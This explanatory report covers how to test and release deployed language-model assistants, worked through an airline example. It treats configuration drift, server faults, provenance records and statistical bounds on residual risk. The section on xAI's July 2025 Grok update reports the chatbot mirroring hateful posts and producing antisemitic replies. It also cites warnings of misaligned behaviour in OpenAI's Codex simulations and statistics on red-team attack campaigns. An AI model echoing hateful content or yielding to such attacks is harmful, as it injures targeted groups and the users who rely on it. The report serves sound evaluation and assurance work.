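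Two more of Tyagi's examples concern the search that selects passages for the model. In one, a company moved its assistant to a platform with a different embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Common questions still worked, but the search returned less precise passages for specialised ones, and the model wrote plausible answers from those passages. In the other, restricted documents lost their permission labels during indexing, so the assistant could show passages to people who had no right to see them. Tyagi gives no figures, so the examples explain how these failures arise but not how common they are.

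The airline can test for all three. To check for outdated pages, it changes a detail in a trial policy, asks about it, and sees whether the answer changes within the 24 hours it claimed. To check the search, it compares the passages selected before and after a move, since the finished answers may not show the loss. To check permissions, it puts an invented phrase in a managers-only document and asks for the phrase as an ordinary passenger.

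### Servers and load

The same model can also give worse replies because of the machines it runs on. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how three separate infrastructure faults degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three families of chips, through its own service and through the Amazon and Google clouds.

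The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributes traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and completed the rollout on its own platform by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September.

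The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers with TPU chips. Some replies to English questions had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

The third fault began on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates), when new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden bug that sometimes made the system drop the most probable word. Anthropic rolled the code back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It did not publish the share of requests affected by the second or third fault.

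Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and released changes to small groups first. Its evaluations still missed the damage, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary so much by chance that a small decline is hard to see. Users complained, but each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so engineers could not readily connect the complaints with a particular change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped.

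The first fault was hard to find at its original size. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, a tester needs 373 requests for a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them, and must then recognise that the reply is worse than usual. The requests also had to come from separate conversations. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one long test session could easily miss the faulty servers. A small share of requests can still affect many people. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

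Many tests would have missed the third fault because it appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It could also come and go depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Batch sizes commonly depend on traffic, so a tester who sends one question at a time to a quiet server may never see such a fault.

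A customer such as the airline cannot inspect its supplier's servers, but it can send the same questions through the live service every day, in separate conversations and at busy hours, and track the failure rate. Anthropic similarly plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

The airline's own software also needs a load test. During a snowstorm, a day's worth of conversations may arrive within an hour. If the document search then takes too long and the assistant answers without the policy page, response times will look good while the answers get worse. Testers should therefore score the quality of the answers under load as well as their speed.

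### The users

Test questions often come from people who know the answers. An airline employee writes, "What are the conditions for a bereavement fare?" A passenger writes, "mum died flying tmrw can i claim some back after". Tyagi warns that real users don't always phrase questions like those in the test set. The passenger also leaves out the route and ticket type, and assumes that a refund after travel is possible. The assistant has to correct that assumption.

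Before launch, the airline can take test questions from call-centre records, removing personal details but keeping the original wording. These questions will still differ from those the live service receives, because people write differently to a machine than they speak to an agent.

### When results from another configuration still help

A team cannot, and need not, repeat every test after every change. Results from another configuration are useful if the team can say whether the difference in configuration raises or lowers them.

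If testers ask 300 questions about bereavement fares with the airline's reply filter switched off and find no wrong promises, the result is a valid worst case for the service with the filter on, provided that the filter only blocks replies and never rewrites them, and that nothing else differs. If they find 12 wrong promises, or 4%, the airline learns how much the filter has to stop. Neither result shows how many correct answers the filter will block, so the team cannot use the test as a worst case for usefulness.

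A separate test of the filter can supply the missing evidence. Suppose the filter stops 90% of wrong promises in that test. The team might multiply 4% by the 10% that get through and expect wrong promises in 0.4% of answers. This is correct only if the filter works as well on the model's own mistakes as on the test examples. If testers wrote crude examples such as "all flights are free today", while the model makes plausible mistakes about deadlines, the filter may stop only half of them, and the true figure would be 2%. Srivastava therefore asks for controls to be tested on cases where the failure has already occurred. The airline could start by testing the filter on the 12 real mistakes, though it would need more than 12 for a reliable rate.

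Evidence about a component stays valid longest when the component doesn't depend on the model. If the payment server rejects every refund above a limit, it will still do so after the model is replaced. The team must still show that every refund passes through this server, including those that staff approve on the assistant's advice.

Test results from an earlier release need to come with a list of everything that has changed since, and a reason why each change cannot affect the claim. Saying that only the hosting has changed is not enough. Tyagi treats a significant change of platform as grounds for a new validation, because an application can run without errors on a new platform and still select different documents.

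The team's answer at the gate can be a short list of differences with a decision beside each one. For release 14 it might look like this:

| Part | In the tests | In the live service | What the airline does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Off | On | Uses the results on wrong promises as a worst case and tests separately for blocked questions |
| Policy pages | Copy from 12 October | Updated daily | Repeats the questions whose pages have changed |
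| Load | One conversation at a time | Up to 2,000 a day, many at once | Repeats a sample at peak load |
| Users | Questions from call-centre records | Loyalty members typing on a website | Starts with a small group |

Load and users differ in almost every test before a launch, so a list that shows no differences usually means that nobody compared the tested service with the one that will go live. It is also a bad sign if the team compiled the list from memory when it could have read the settings from the running service. Recording those settings so that an outsider can match them to a release is a separate problem.

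### Staging, shadow running and canary release

Teams have three common ways to bring the tested service closer to the live one. Staging runs a copy of the whole service on separate machines without real users. In shadow running, the new version receives a copy of real users' messages while the old version keeps answering them, and the team examines the new version's replies without sending them. A canary release gives the new version to a small share of real users.

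| | Staging | Shadow running | Canary release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | Whether the parts work together and the permissions hold; how the service copes with failures that testers cause | How the new version answers real questions, in their real proportions and at real load | How people react to the replies, and what happens to them afterwards |
| What it leaves open | Real questions, real traffic, real consequences | How a conversation would have continued; the effects of any action | Rare failures, slow harm, behaviour at full load |
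| What users are exposed to | Nothing, if the copy cannot reach live systems | A second system processes their data; possible slowdowns | Every fault of the new version |

Srivastava distinguishes between evidence about components, about trajectories (the ordered record of what the service retrieved, requested and did) and about outcomes for people, records and money. Staging can supply the first two, but much of the evidence about outcomes comes only from contact with real users, however many staging tests the service passes.

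Shadow running works best for the first message in a conversation, because after that the passenger is replying to the old version. If the new version asks for the ticket type, the passenger never sees the question, and their next message doesn't answer it. The team also has to disconnect or simulate every tool that changes something, or one request could lead to two refunds. It needs a legal basis for sending passengers' messages to a second system. An airline without an existing assistant has no traffic to copy, though it can replay old call-centre chats.

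According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI did something similar when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation involving more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding tool Codex, and Astra produced roughly half as many of the more serious warnings about misaligned behaviour. A test of that size can reveal problems too rare to appear in a few hundred handwritten questions. But OpenAI's own tasks may differ from its customers' tasks, so the comparison still needs an argument that its results apply to users.

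A canary release produces the most realistic evidence, but often very little of it. At 2,000 conversations a day, a 1% canary receives 20. If twenty members a day ask about bereavement fares, the canary receives one such question every five days. It would take 145 days to collect the 29 answers, all correct, needed to support the airline's threshold of one wrong answer in ten, and the claim covers only 30 days. A 10% canary would need about 15 days. The airline can shorten this by sending more bereavement questions to the new version, but that exposes more bereaved passengers to it. Or it can rely on replayed questions for that claim and use the canary for more common questions.

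A canary made up of the airline's employees will miss the problems of people who don't know the fare rules, so the team should choose randomly among the users the claim covers. Somebody also has to read the conversations or follow up with the passengers, because crash counts alone won't reveal wrong fares.

In Anthropic's case, a canary release on 5 August could not have revealed the effect of a traffic change on 29 August. The traffic change involved no new model, but it was still a release and needed its own check of the quality of replies.

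### Testing in production before release

Developers often object that nobody can test a service in production before it is in production. A test environment lacks real users and real consequences, so a requirement for evidence from the live service seems impossible to meet. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's science department (DSIT) and its cyber security centre (NCSC), makes a related point about the government's own work. It describes what can be learned from evaluation in synthetic environments as limited.

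"Production" covers both the live machines and the public, and a team can test on the machines before it lets the public in. It can install release 14 on the live servers, with the live prompt, filters, credentials and policy pages, and open it only to test accounts. Testers then use the same service that passengers will get, apart from the load and the users. They can generate artificial traffic at night to test the load, and shadow running can add real questions. The team therefore has little excuse for reaching the gate without having tested the live prompt and permissions.

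The objection does hold for how real users react to the system and how it affects them. The airline can handle this with two decisions. It first asks for permission only to serve a small group for a few weeks, and the evidence from staging and shadow running must be enough to justify that on its own. It then uses the results from that group to decide about everyone else.

The two-step approach also depends on the airline being able to correct mistakes. It can call a passenger who was given the wrong fare and pay the difference, but it cannot undo the harm to someone who missed a funeral because the assistant wrongly said that no seats were available. Where a mistake could cause that kind of harm, the airline should keep the task with staff until it has enough evidence from tests that put no passengers at risk.

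## Can anyone check which evidence belongs to which release

Suppose the airline tested the right version of its assistant, with the live prompt and permissions. Three weeks after launch, a passenger complains about a wrong answer on bereavement fares, and an auditor asks for the tests behind the release. The team finds a folder with four reports, two of them called "final". Nobody remembers which one describes release 14, so the auditor cannot use the tests, even if they were good.

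Evidence provenance is the record of what a team tested, when, in which configuration, who ran the tests and what the results were. With a good record, someone who wasn't there can trace the running service to the right report, or a report to the releases it covers.

### What to write down

Srivastava proposes an "Evidence Validity Register" with one entry for each piece of evidence that a claim relies on. With a few additions for language models, an entry contains:

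- the claim, the test, and where to find the full traces
- the configuration: model, prompts, tools, permissions, document sources, memory, workflow, data, safeguards and monitoring
- the conditions of the test, such as load and language
- the date, the owner of the evidence, and who ran the test
- the counts, the uncertainty and any failed runs
- the scoring rule, and the version of any model that scored the replies
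- a review date, an expiry date, and the changes that end its validity sooner
- the release decisions that depend on it

The scoring model is easy to forget. If a language model scores the assistant's answers, a supplier's update to that model can lower the measured failure rate from 8% to 5% even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Copying the whole configuration into every entry invites mistakes, so the team can write it once, in a release manifest, and refer to that. An invented manifest for release 14 might look like this:

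| Component | Version | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier's dated version of 22 September 2026 | None (the supplier hosts it) |
| Prompt template | 31 | 7be1… |
| Code that assembles each request | Build 5120 | 90d3… |
| Policy pages and search index | Rebuilt every night by job 8 | A new one each night |
| Booking tool | 2.3 | c04a… |
| Permissions | Read the member's own booking; refund tool disconnected | 1f6e… |
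| Reply filter | 9, switched on | e852… |
| Handover rules for staff | 4 | 3d9b… |

Most of the rows cover things other than the model. Lowenstein Sandler's *Part A*, a law firm's guide to AI governance records, argues that behaviour often changes more after an edit to a prompt, tool permission, document source or safety filter than after a change of model. The firm gives no figures for this, but staff can alter any of the four in an afternoon without asking the supplier.

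### From a test report to an exact version

The last column of the manifest contains cryptographic digests, which are fixed-length codes that a program calculates from files. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the first eight from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so files with matching digests can be treated as identical.

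A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact text. An attestation is a signed statement about something that it identifies by digest. For release 14, the airline could use them as follows:

1. The build system calculates a digest for each component that the airline controls and writes it into the manifest. It then calculates the digest of the manifest, say b61f…, which identifies the whole release.
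2. The test system fetches those components, checks their digests, starts the service and runs the tests.
3. It signs an attestation that release b61f… gave 9 wrong answers to 300 questions from test set 6 on 20 October, and includes the digest of the full report.
4. The person who decides on the release signs another attestation, which allows b61f… to serve loyalty members until 1 December.
5. Before it starts the service, the deployment system recalculates the digests from the files it is about to run. It looks for both attestations for that release, checks the signatures against its list of trusted public keys, and checks the end date.
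6. If anything is missing or does not match, it refuses the new version and leaves the old one running.

If somebody changes the prompt after the tests, even to correct a spelling mistake, the prompt has a new digest, and so does the manifest. No attestation exists for the new digest, so the deployment system refuses the release. If the team goes back to an earlier prompt, the old digest returns and the old evidence applies again, as long as it has not expired and nothing else has changed.

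The index of policy pages is rebuilt every night, so it needs a different rule. Otherwise, the deployment system would refuse the service every morning. The airline can approve the job that builds the index and have that job sign each night's copy. The service then accepts any copy that has the job's signature and is less than 24 hours old.

An engineer with direct access to the servers can edit a file after the initial check, so the airline should repeat the comparison while the service runs.

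### Tools that exist in 2026

The airline can use existing formats. In-toto, an open-source project, defines a general structure for attestations. Each attestation has a subject identified by its digest, a statement type, and content that depends on the type. SLSA is an industry specification for showing where software came from, and its provenance records use the in-toto structure. SLSA version 1.2 has a build track with three levels of protection and a new source track, which covers how developers change and review code.

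SLSA's approach is to examine a few build platforms closely, trust their keys, and then check every package automatically. A package registry can reject uploads not built from the official source code, and a customer's software can reject downloads from an unknown builder. In the attack on Codecov, a software company, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to a location from which customers downloaded directly. According to SLSA, a provenance record would have shown that the file had not been built as expected.

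The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models in April 2025. The tool calculates a digest for each file in a model and signs the list of digests, so a company that downloads an open model can check that it has the publisher's files.

These tools leave the content of an AI test report largely to whoever writes it. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a standard record that ties each test result to the digest of the component tested and includes the metric, value and conditions. A gate then compares the records with a written policy and blocks a release that falls short. The only demonstration is an illustrative chatbot, and it includes a step that an airline should not copy. The pipeline merges 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 new ones that are 80% accurate, then records the weighted average of 92% for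 the combined collection without a new test. The average is correct, but the new documents contain half of the errors (400 of 800). If passengers mostly ask about the new pages, the answers will be much worse than 92% suggests.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on a test report shows that the holder of a particular key signed the report and that nobody has altered it since. Signing does not make the test any better, so the airline could sign a report on five easy questions and every check in the deployment system would still succeed.

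SLSA has the same limit for ordinary software. It does not show whether developers wrote the code carefully, and it does not cover companies that deliberately produce malicious programs. A signature also proves little if an attacker controls the machine that signs. The SolarWinds attackers compromised the build platform and inserted malicious behaviour during each build, which is why SLSA's higher levels require stronger protection of the platform.

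The deployment system can check that a test was run on this release. Someone who knows about fares still has to read the test questions and decide whether they were worth asking.

### A model that the customer cannot hash

The airline cannot calculate a digest for a model that runs on its supplier's computers. It can only put a name in the manifest, and it has to trust the supplier to keep the same model behind that name.

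The manifest should therefore contain a dated version name, which is meant to refer to only one checkpoint. If it contains an alias such as "latest", the entry still matches after the supplier changes the model, so the deployment system won't block the new one. Under *Statement 35* of the Digital Transformation Agency's standard for government AI systems, Australian agencies should understand what automatic model updates would do in production and whether they can disable them. They should also include the reason for each update in their change records.

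Even a model name that includes a date identifies only part of what the supplier runs, as Anthropic's server faults of 2025 showed. The contract should therefore list the changes the supplier must announce, including new safety filters, the routing of requests to other models and the retirement of old versions. The notice period has to be longer than the time the customer needs to retest. If retesting takes the airline three weeks, two weeks' notice forces it to choose between an untested model and no service. The airline should also log the model name returned with each reply, if the supplier provides one.

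The airline can also detect unannounced model changes by comparing each week's results on the fixed questions it sends to catch server faults. Repeating the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive than drawing new ones. Suppose the assistant gets 10 of 200 questions wrong one week and 20 the next. If the airline treats the two weeks as separate samples, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But if it compares the answers question by question and finds that 12 went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the probability is about 1.3%.

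Weekly tests also produce false alarms. An airline that investigates every result with a probability below 5% can expect two or three false alarms a year, and at 1% about one every two years. It should keep the questions private so that nobody tunes the service to them, and replace them occasionally. A steady score doesn't prove that the model is the same, because a change may affect questions outside the set.

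### Who ran the tests, and which results they kept

A signature identifies who produced the evidence, and the person at the gate then has to judge how much that producer wanted the service to pass. Srivastava distinguishes four levels of independence. In the airline's case they would be:

| Level | Who produces the evidence | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or operates the system | The assistant's own developers |
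| I1 | A separate team in the same reporting line | Testers who report to the same head of digital services |
| I2 | An independent function with its own reporting line | Internal audit |
| I3 | An external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome | A testing laboratory with a fixed fee and no other work at stake |

An outside consultant who hopes for more work from the developers does not meet the condition for I3. A supplier's tests of its own model, however thorough, are I0 evidence about that model. Srivastava does not accept I0 evidence alone where a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm. An independent result can still be wrong, and an outsider who knows nothing about fares may write a worse test than the developers. Srivastava's hypothesis that independent testers find failures that self-assessment misses is plausible but untested.

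An independent team can still choose to report only its best result. A service that is wrong one time in ten has only a 4.7% chance of passing the airline's test, which requires answering 29 questions with no errors. If the team may run the test ten times with fresh questions and report one clean run, the chance rises to 38%.

Registering the test beforehand prevents this. The team adds the number of runs to its dated record of the questions, scoring rule and threshold, then sends a digest of that plan to someone outside the team. The questions stay secret, but any later change to the plan would produce a different digest. The test system then numbers every run, the report has to account for every number, and the person at the gate asks for any run that is missing.

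A team may have a legitimate reason to repeat a test, such as a server crash halfway through or a fault it has since fixed. The failed run should stay in the record with the reason, because a record that contains only successes suggests that the team selected which runs to keep. Somebody other than the developers should agree to exclude the failed run from the results. In Srivastava's invented refund example, the initial failed or inconclusive results stay in the same table as the retests, so readers can see that the service passed only after the team added a control.

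### The Grok update of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and described this as independent of the underlying language model. A record limited to the model would miss a change like this.

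According to xAI's posts in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. xAI removed instructions experimentally to find the harmful ones. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". xAI explained that when the post was hateful, Grok followed its tone instead of refusing.

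*groks instructies*, an unofficial web page, reproduces what appears to be the full statement. The text matches Engadget's quotations and contains more technical detail, including a list of 11 added instructions. In it, xAI says it tests each new language model first by itself and then connected to the Grok account, with its prompt and tools. xAI does not say whether it tested the 7 July update in either way. It also says that other services using Grok's models were unaffected, which is consistent with a fault outside the model.

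A digest of the model would have been the same before and after the update, and so might a digest of the prompt file, if the code added the instructions afterwards. The airline can detect such changes by sending an invented passenger's question through the live software, with a fixed date and fixed documents, and calculating a digest of the complete text that reaches the model. If that digest changes without a new release, something upstream of the model has changed. This test could miss code that adds text only in certain conversations, so the airline should also compare the fixed parts of a sample of real requests.

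Publishing the prompt would not have been enough either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about political correctness does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. He recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. Without an independent record of what ran that night, outsiders have only xAI's account of the cause. Musk's explanation on 9 July had been that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

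In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI plans a full assessment of systemic risk at least once a year, with smaller evaluations at "trigger points" in between. Any company with such a plan has to include changes to the code around the model among its triggers, or an update like the one in July 2025 would not lead to an evaluation.

### Which changes void which evidence

Zhao and Srivastava both propose rechecking only the evidence that depends on the part that changed. The airline would hardly ever release anything if it repeated every test after every change, but its evidence would soon be out of date if it repeated none.

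In Srivastava's scheme, each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components on which it depends and how strongly. A change then has an effect that depends on its size:

| How strongly the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

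Evidence marked "review" needs a person to confirm that it still holds. Evidence marked "retest" cannot support new decisions until someone repeats the test, but it can support the current release until a stated deadline. "Invalid" evidence no longer counts, and the claim it supported becomes unresolved. If a release decision relied on evidence now marked "retest" or "invalid", the person responsible must reconsider it. Evidence without declared dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so a team can't avoid retests by leaving the list empty.

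The result is only as accurate as the declared dependencies. In Srivastava's refund example, a major model update invalidates the evidence that a server rejects refunds above the limit. But the server is supposed to reject them whatever the model requests, so one could argue that the evidence barely depends on the model. Srivastava acknowledges that the declared dependencies are assumptions, chosen to reproduce a published table.

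The size of a change is harder to judge than the dependencies. "Patch", "minor" and "major" come from software version numbers, and a new sentence in a prompt looks like a patch. In Srivastava's example, a patch to the prompt affects no evidence. But the instructions that xAI blamed were only three short lines. The airline should therefore judge the size of a prompt change by its effect, and run the fixed questions before anyone calls it a patch.

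Many small changes can also add up, and Srivastava's only advice on this is that organisations set a limit. Suppose the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and each of twenty prompt edits adds 0.3 percentage points. A test of reasonable size would not detect the effect of any single edit, but after the twentieth the error rate is 11%, above the assistant's threshold of 10%. The airline can compare each new version with the last fully tested release instead of the version before it, and require a full test after, say, five patches.

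### The UK rules for updates

The UK Government's reference operating model takes a different approach. The required checks depend on the kind of change and on the risk tier of the service:

| Change | Low risk | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or configuration | Colleague reviews and logs it | Review, plus a rerun of standard tests | Change board and canary release | The same, plus a rollback rehearsal and respect for change freezes |
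| Retraining | Comparison with the baseline | Rerun of the evaluation | Full re-evaluation and expert review | Independent revalidation, with provision for an external audit |
| New version of the department's own model | Version number and list of changes | Rerun of the evaluation and a check of service targets | Canary release at 5%, 25%, then 100%, with a kill switch | Quarterly recertification takes precedence |
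| Supplier changes the model | Notify the owner | Standard tests and a check for new bias | Pause, revalidate and update the public record | Halt until revalidated and signed off by the senior responsible owner |
| Knowledge base | Spot check | Comparison of unsupported claims with the baseline | Expert panel and factual tests | Experts, independent evaluation and an audit of citations |

The model forbids "silent updates" at every tier, so each change must have an entry in the model registry and the decision log. This is a better default than Srivastava's for prompts, because even a small edit to a high-risk service goes before a board and then to a limited share of users. But the rule applies regardless of what the evidence depends on, and it can require a lot of work for little benefit. If the policy pages of a high-risk service changed every day, the service would need a panel of experts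 every day, unless the department exempted routine corrections.

The rules for supplier changes also conflict. The text applies a "presumption to pause" to all tiers until revalidation is complete, but under the table, the team running a low-risk service only has to notify the owner. A department that adopts the model has to decide in advance which rule to follow, because it may learn of a change only after the supplier's new model has started answering the public.

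### Trying out the record

A team can have a registry, signatures and a policy on changes, and still be unable to connect them. Lowenstein Sandler advises buyers of governance software to ask for a live demonstration in which somebody changes a prompt, tool or filter and the software produces a traceable record the buyer can export. The airline can test its own record in a similar way. The person at the release gate picks a reply the assistant sent last Tuesday and asks the team for the manifest in force at that moment, the tests of that version, the failed runs and the decision that allowed it to run.

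If the team has to ask the engineer who "knows how it was set up", the record is incomplete. A report that names only the model could belong to any release that uses it. If the prompt has changed four times since September and the manifest hasn't changed, the team has been releasing versions without a record. If the attestation is dated after the passenger's complaint, somebody has assembled the evidence to fit the release. The person approving the release should then ask what the service was running on before that date.

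## What risk remains after the safeguards

The records now show which tests belong to release 14. The person deciding whether it goes live also needs to know what could still go wrong, and they can't learn that from "residual risk: low". Two managers can agree that a risk is low when one means one wrong answer a year and the other means one a day.

A residual risk that someone can accept names the event, the people it harms, how badly, whether anyone can undo the harm, how often it could happen at most, and what the team does not know. For bereavement fares, the airline might write:

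The remaining risk is that the assistant gives a loyalty member a wrong answer about bereavement fares, which could lead them to overpay by up to £400. The airline can repay the money if it learns of the mistake, but it cannot make up for a trip the member cancelled because the fare looked too high. In tests, 9 of 300 of these answers were wrong, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 5.2% (one-sided 95% limit). At twenty questions a day, that is up to about 31 wrong answers in thirty days. We do not know how many members act on an answer without opening the policy page, or how the assistant responds when nobody mentions a death.

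The testers measured an error rate of 3%, or 18 wrong answers in thirty days. The statement uses 5.2% because the test covered only a sample of 300 questions, and the true rate could plausibly be that high. Srivastava requires the team either to give an upper bound of this kind or to state explicitly that it cannot, so that nobody reads an empty field as zero.

### When no test failed

Zero is most tempting when every test has passed. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is p. Each trial then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

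(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a service passes 29 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 9.8%. A service with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 29. For larger tests with no failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit, so the formula for the upper limit uses 0.025 instead of 0.05. The same 29 clean trials give an upper limit of 11.9%, which is above the airline's threshold of one in ten.

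| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed, one-sided | Clean trials needed, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

Srivastava's preprint uses the one-sided convention for numbers of trials but reports a two-sided limit of 6.0% for 60 clean runs of an agent. The one-sided limit would be 4.9%, so with a threshold of 5% the agent would pass only under the one-sided convention. That convention suits a gate better because the team only needs to know whether the rate is too high, but either works if the team writes down its choice before testing.

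*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a preprint on automated evaluation, is a good example of how to report a clean result. An evaluator admitted no false signals from 20 components. The preprint reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, compares it with a 20% tolerance set beforehand, and explicitly does not conclude that the evaluator has no false positives.

### What the bound assumes

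The calculation only holds if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and the scorer catches every failure. If the scorer misses half of the wrong answers, 299 trials with no recorded failures only rule out a failure rate of 2% or higher.

Test results are often not independent because testers reword the same question. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the airline's 300 questions were 30 questions in ten versions each, a correlation of 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 158 independent trials. A clean result would then rule out failure rates above roughly 2%, instead of 1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly when calculating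 the figure to report.

A test can also count failures in the wrong unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful output for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't use the card to calculate the rate of harmful responses, which is the rate users face.

An attacker deliberately breaks the assumptions behind a bound based on passengers' questions. A phrasing that defeats the assistant may come up in only one in 3,000 conversations with passengers, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online. Srivastava adds that the number of attempts changes with the service and its safeguards, so a result holds only for the effort and version tested. The statement of remaining risk therefore needs a separate entry for attacks, because the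 bound doesn't cover them.

For attacks, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each to the last reply. If ten experts each run such a campaign and all fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 26% of campaigns. Treating the 1,000 messages as separate trials would give a bound of 0.3%, which is wrong because messages within a campaign depend on each other.

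A failed campaign can still be good evidence of safety if the attackers would probably have beaten a weak service. In Kaur's illustration, they succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with a safe system. It would take about 4,400 ordinary test prompts to get equally strong evidence about a harm that occurs once in a thousand responses. If the attackers also beat 85% of the safe systems, a failed campaign is only one and a half times as likely with a safe one. The airline can test its attackers on a copy of the assistant with known weaknesses, but it is harder to measure how often they beat a service that is safe enough.

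### From a rate to a number of people

The release claim allows 2,000 conversations a day, or 60,000 in thirty days. Suppose the airline runs 2,995 test conversations and none reveals another passenger's booking. The failure rate is then below 0.1%, which still allows up to 60 breaches in thirty days. The true number may be zero, but the airline said it would not tolerate even one.

The airline would need about 180,000 conversations without a breach to lower the limit to one expected breach, three times as many as it is asking permission to serve. Even then, if the true rate were at that limit, there would be a 63% chance of at least one breach. The airline should instead make the booking system return only the signed-in member's own booking, whatever the model requests, and test that check directly.

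Some researchers try to forecast rare failures without testing at full scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful output, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to larger numbers. Its forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test, and it did not study queries that differ in kind from the test queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of harmful queries to reliably forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. But the set consisted of 309 queries in 25 paraphrases each. If both groups included paraphrases of the same query, the task was easier than forecasting failures on new users' queries.

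The other approach is to make the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated deployment gave informative estimates of later misbehaviour rates and did better than tests built from deliberately difficult production data. Simulations based on public chat datasets also worked, which would help a company without traffic of its own.

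An average also doesn't show when failures happen together. One outdated policy page could make every answer about bereavement fares wrong until somebody notices. If that took three days, 60 passengers would be misinformed. Srivastava asks for at least one severe but plausible scenario of this kind wherever the possible harm is serious. The airline doesn't have to estimate the scenario's probability, but it does have to show that it could cope, for example by finding and calling all 60 passengers.

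### How much a safeguard counts

Srivastava calculates the expected loss from a failure by multiplying the probability of the failure, the probability that it causes harm despite the safeguards, and the average severity of that harm. In the earlier filter example, a wrong promise reaches passengers in 0.4% of answers, or in 2% if the filter is weaker than it appeared in testing. If each wrong promise costs £200, the expected loss over 600 questions is £480, or £2,400 with the weaker filter.

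When tests are small, a team can claim much less for a safeguard than the raw results suggest. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it, so the safeguard appears to prevent 96% of the harm. Srivastava divides the highest plausible rate with the safeguard by the lowest plausible rate without it and gets 0.41, so the team may claim only that the safeguard prevents 59% of the harm.

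His scale for safeguards has four levels: the safeguard exists, someone has reviewed its design, tests have shown that it meets thresholds set in advance, and an independent party has verified those tests. Where the harm could be severe or irreversible, a safeguard must reach at least the third level before the team may rely on it. The same applies to people. An employee who approves refunds counts as a safeguard only if the airline has slipped incorrect refunds into their normal work and measured how many they stopped.

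Teams tend to multiply the miss rates of two safeguards to estimate how much gets past both, which is correct only if the safeguards miss cases independently. If a filter misses 5% of wrong promises and a second check independently misses 5%, then 0.25% get past both, or two to three in every 1,000 wrong promises. The rate rises to 5%, or 50 in every 1,000, if both safeguards miss the same cases.

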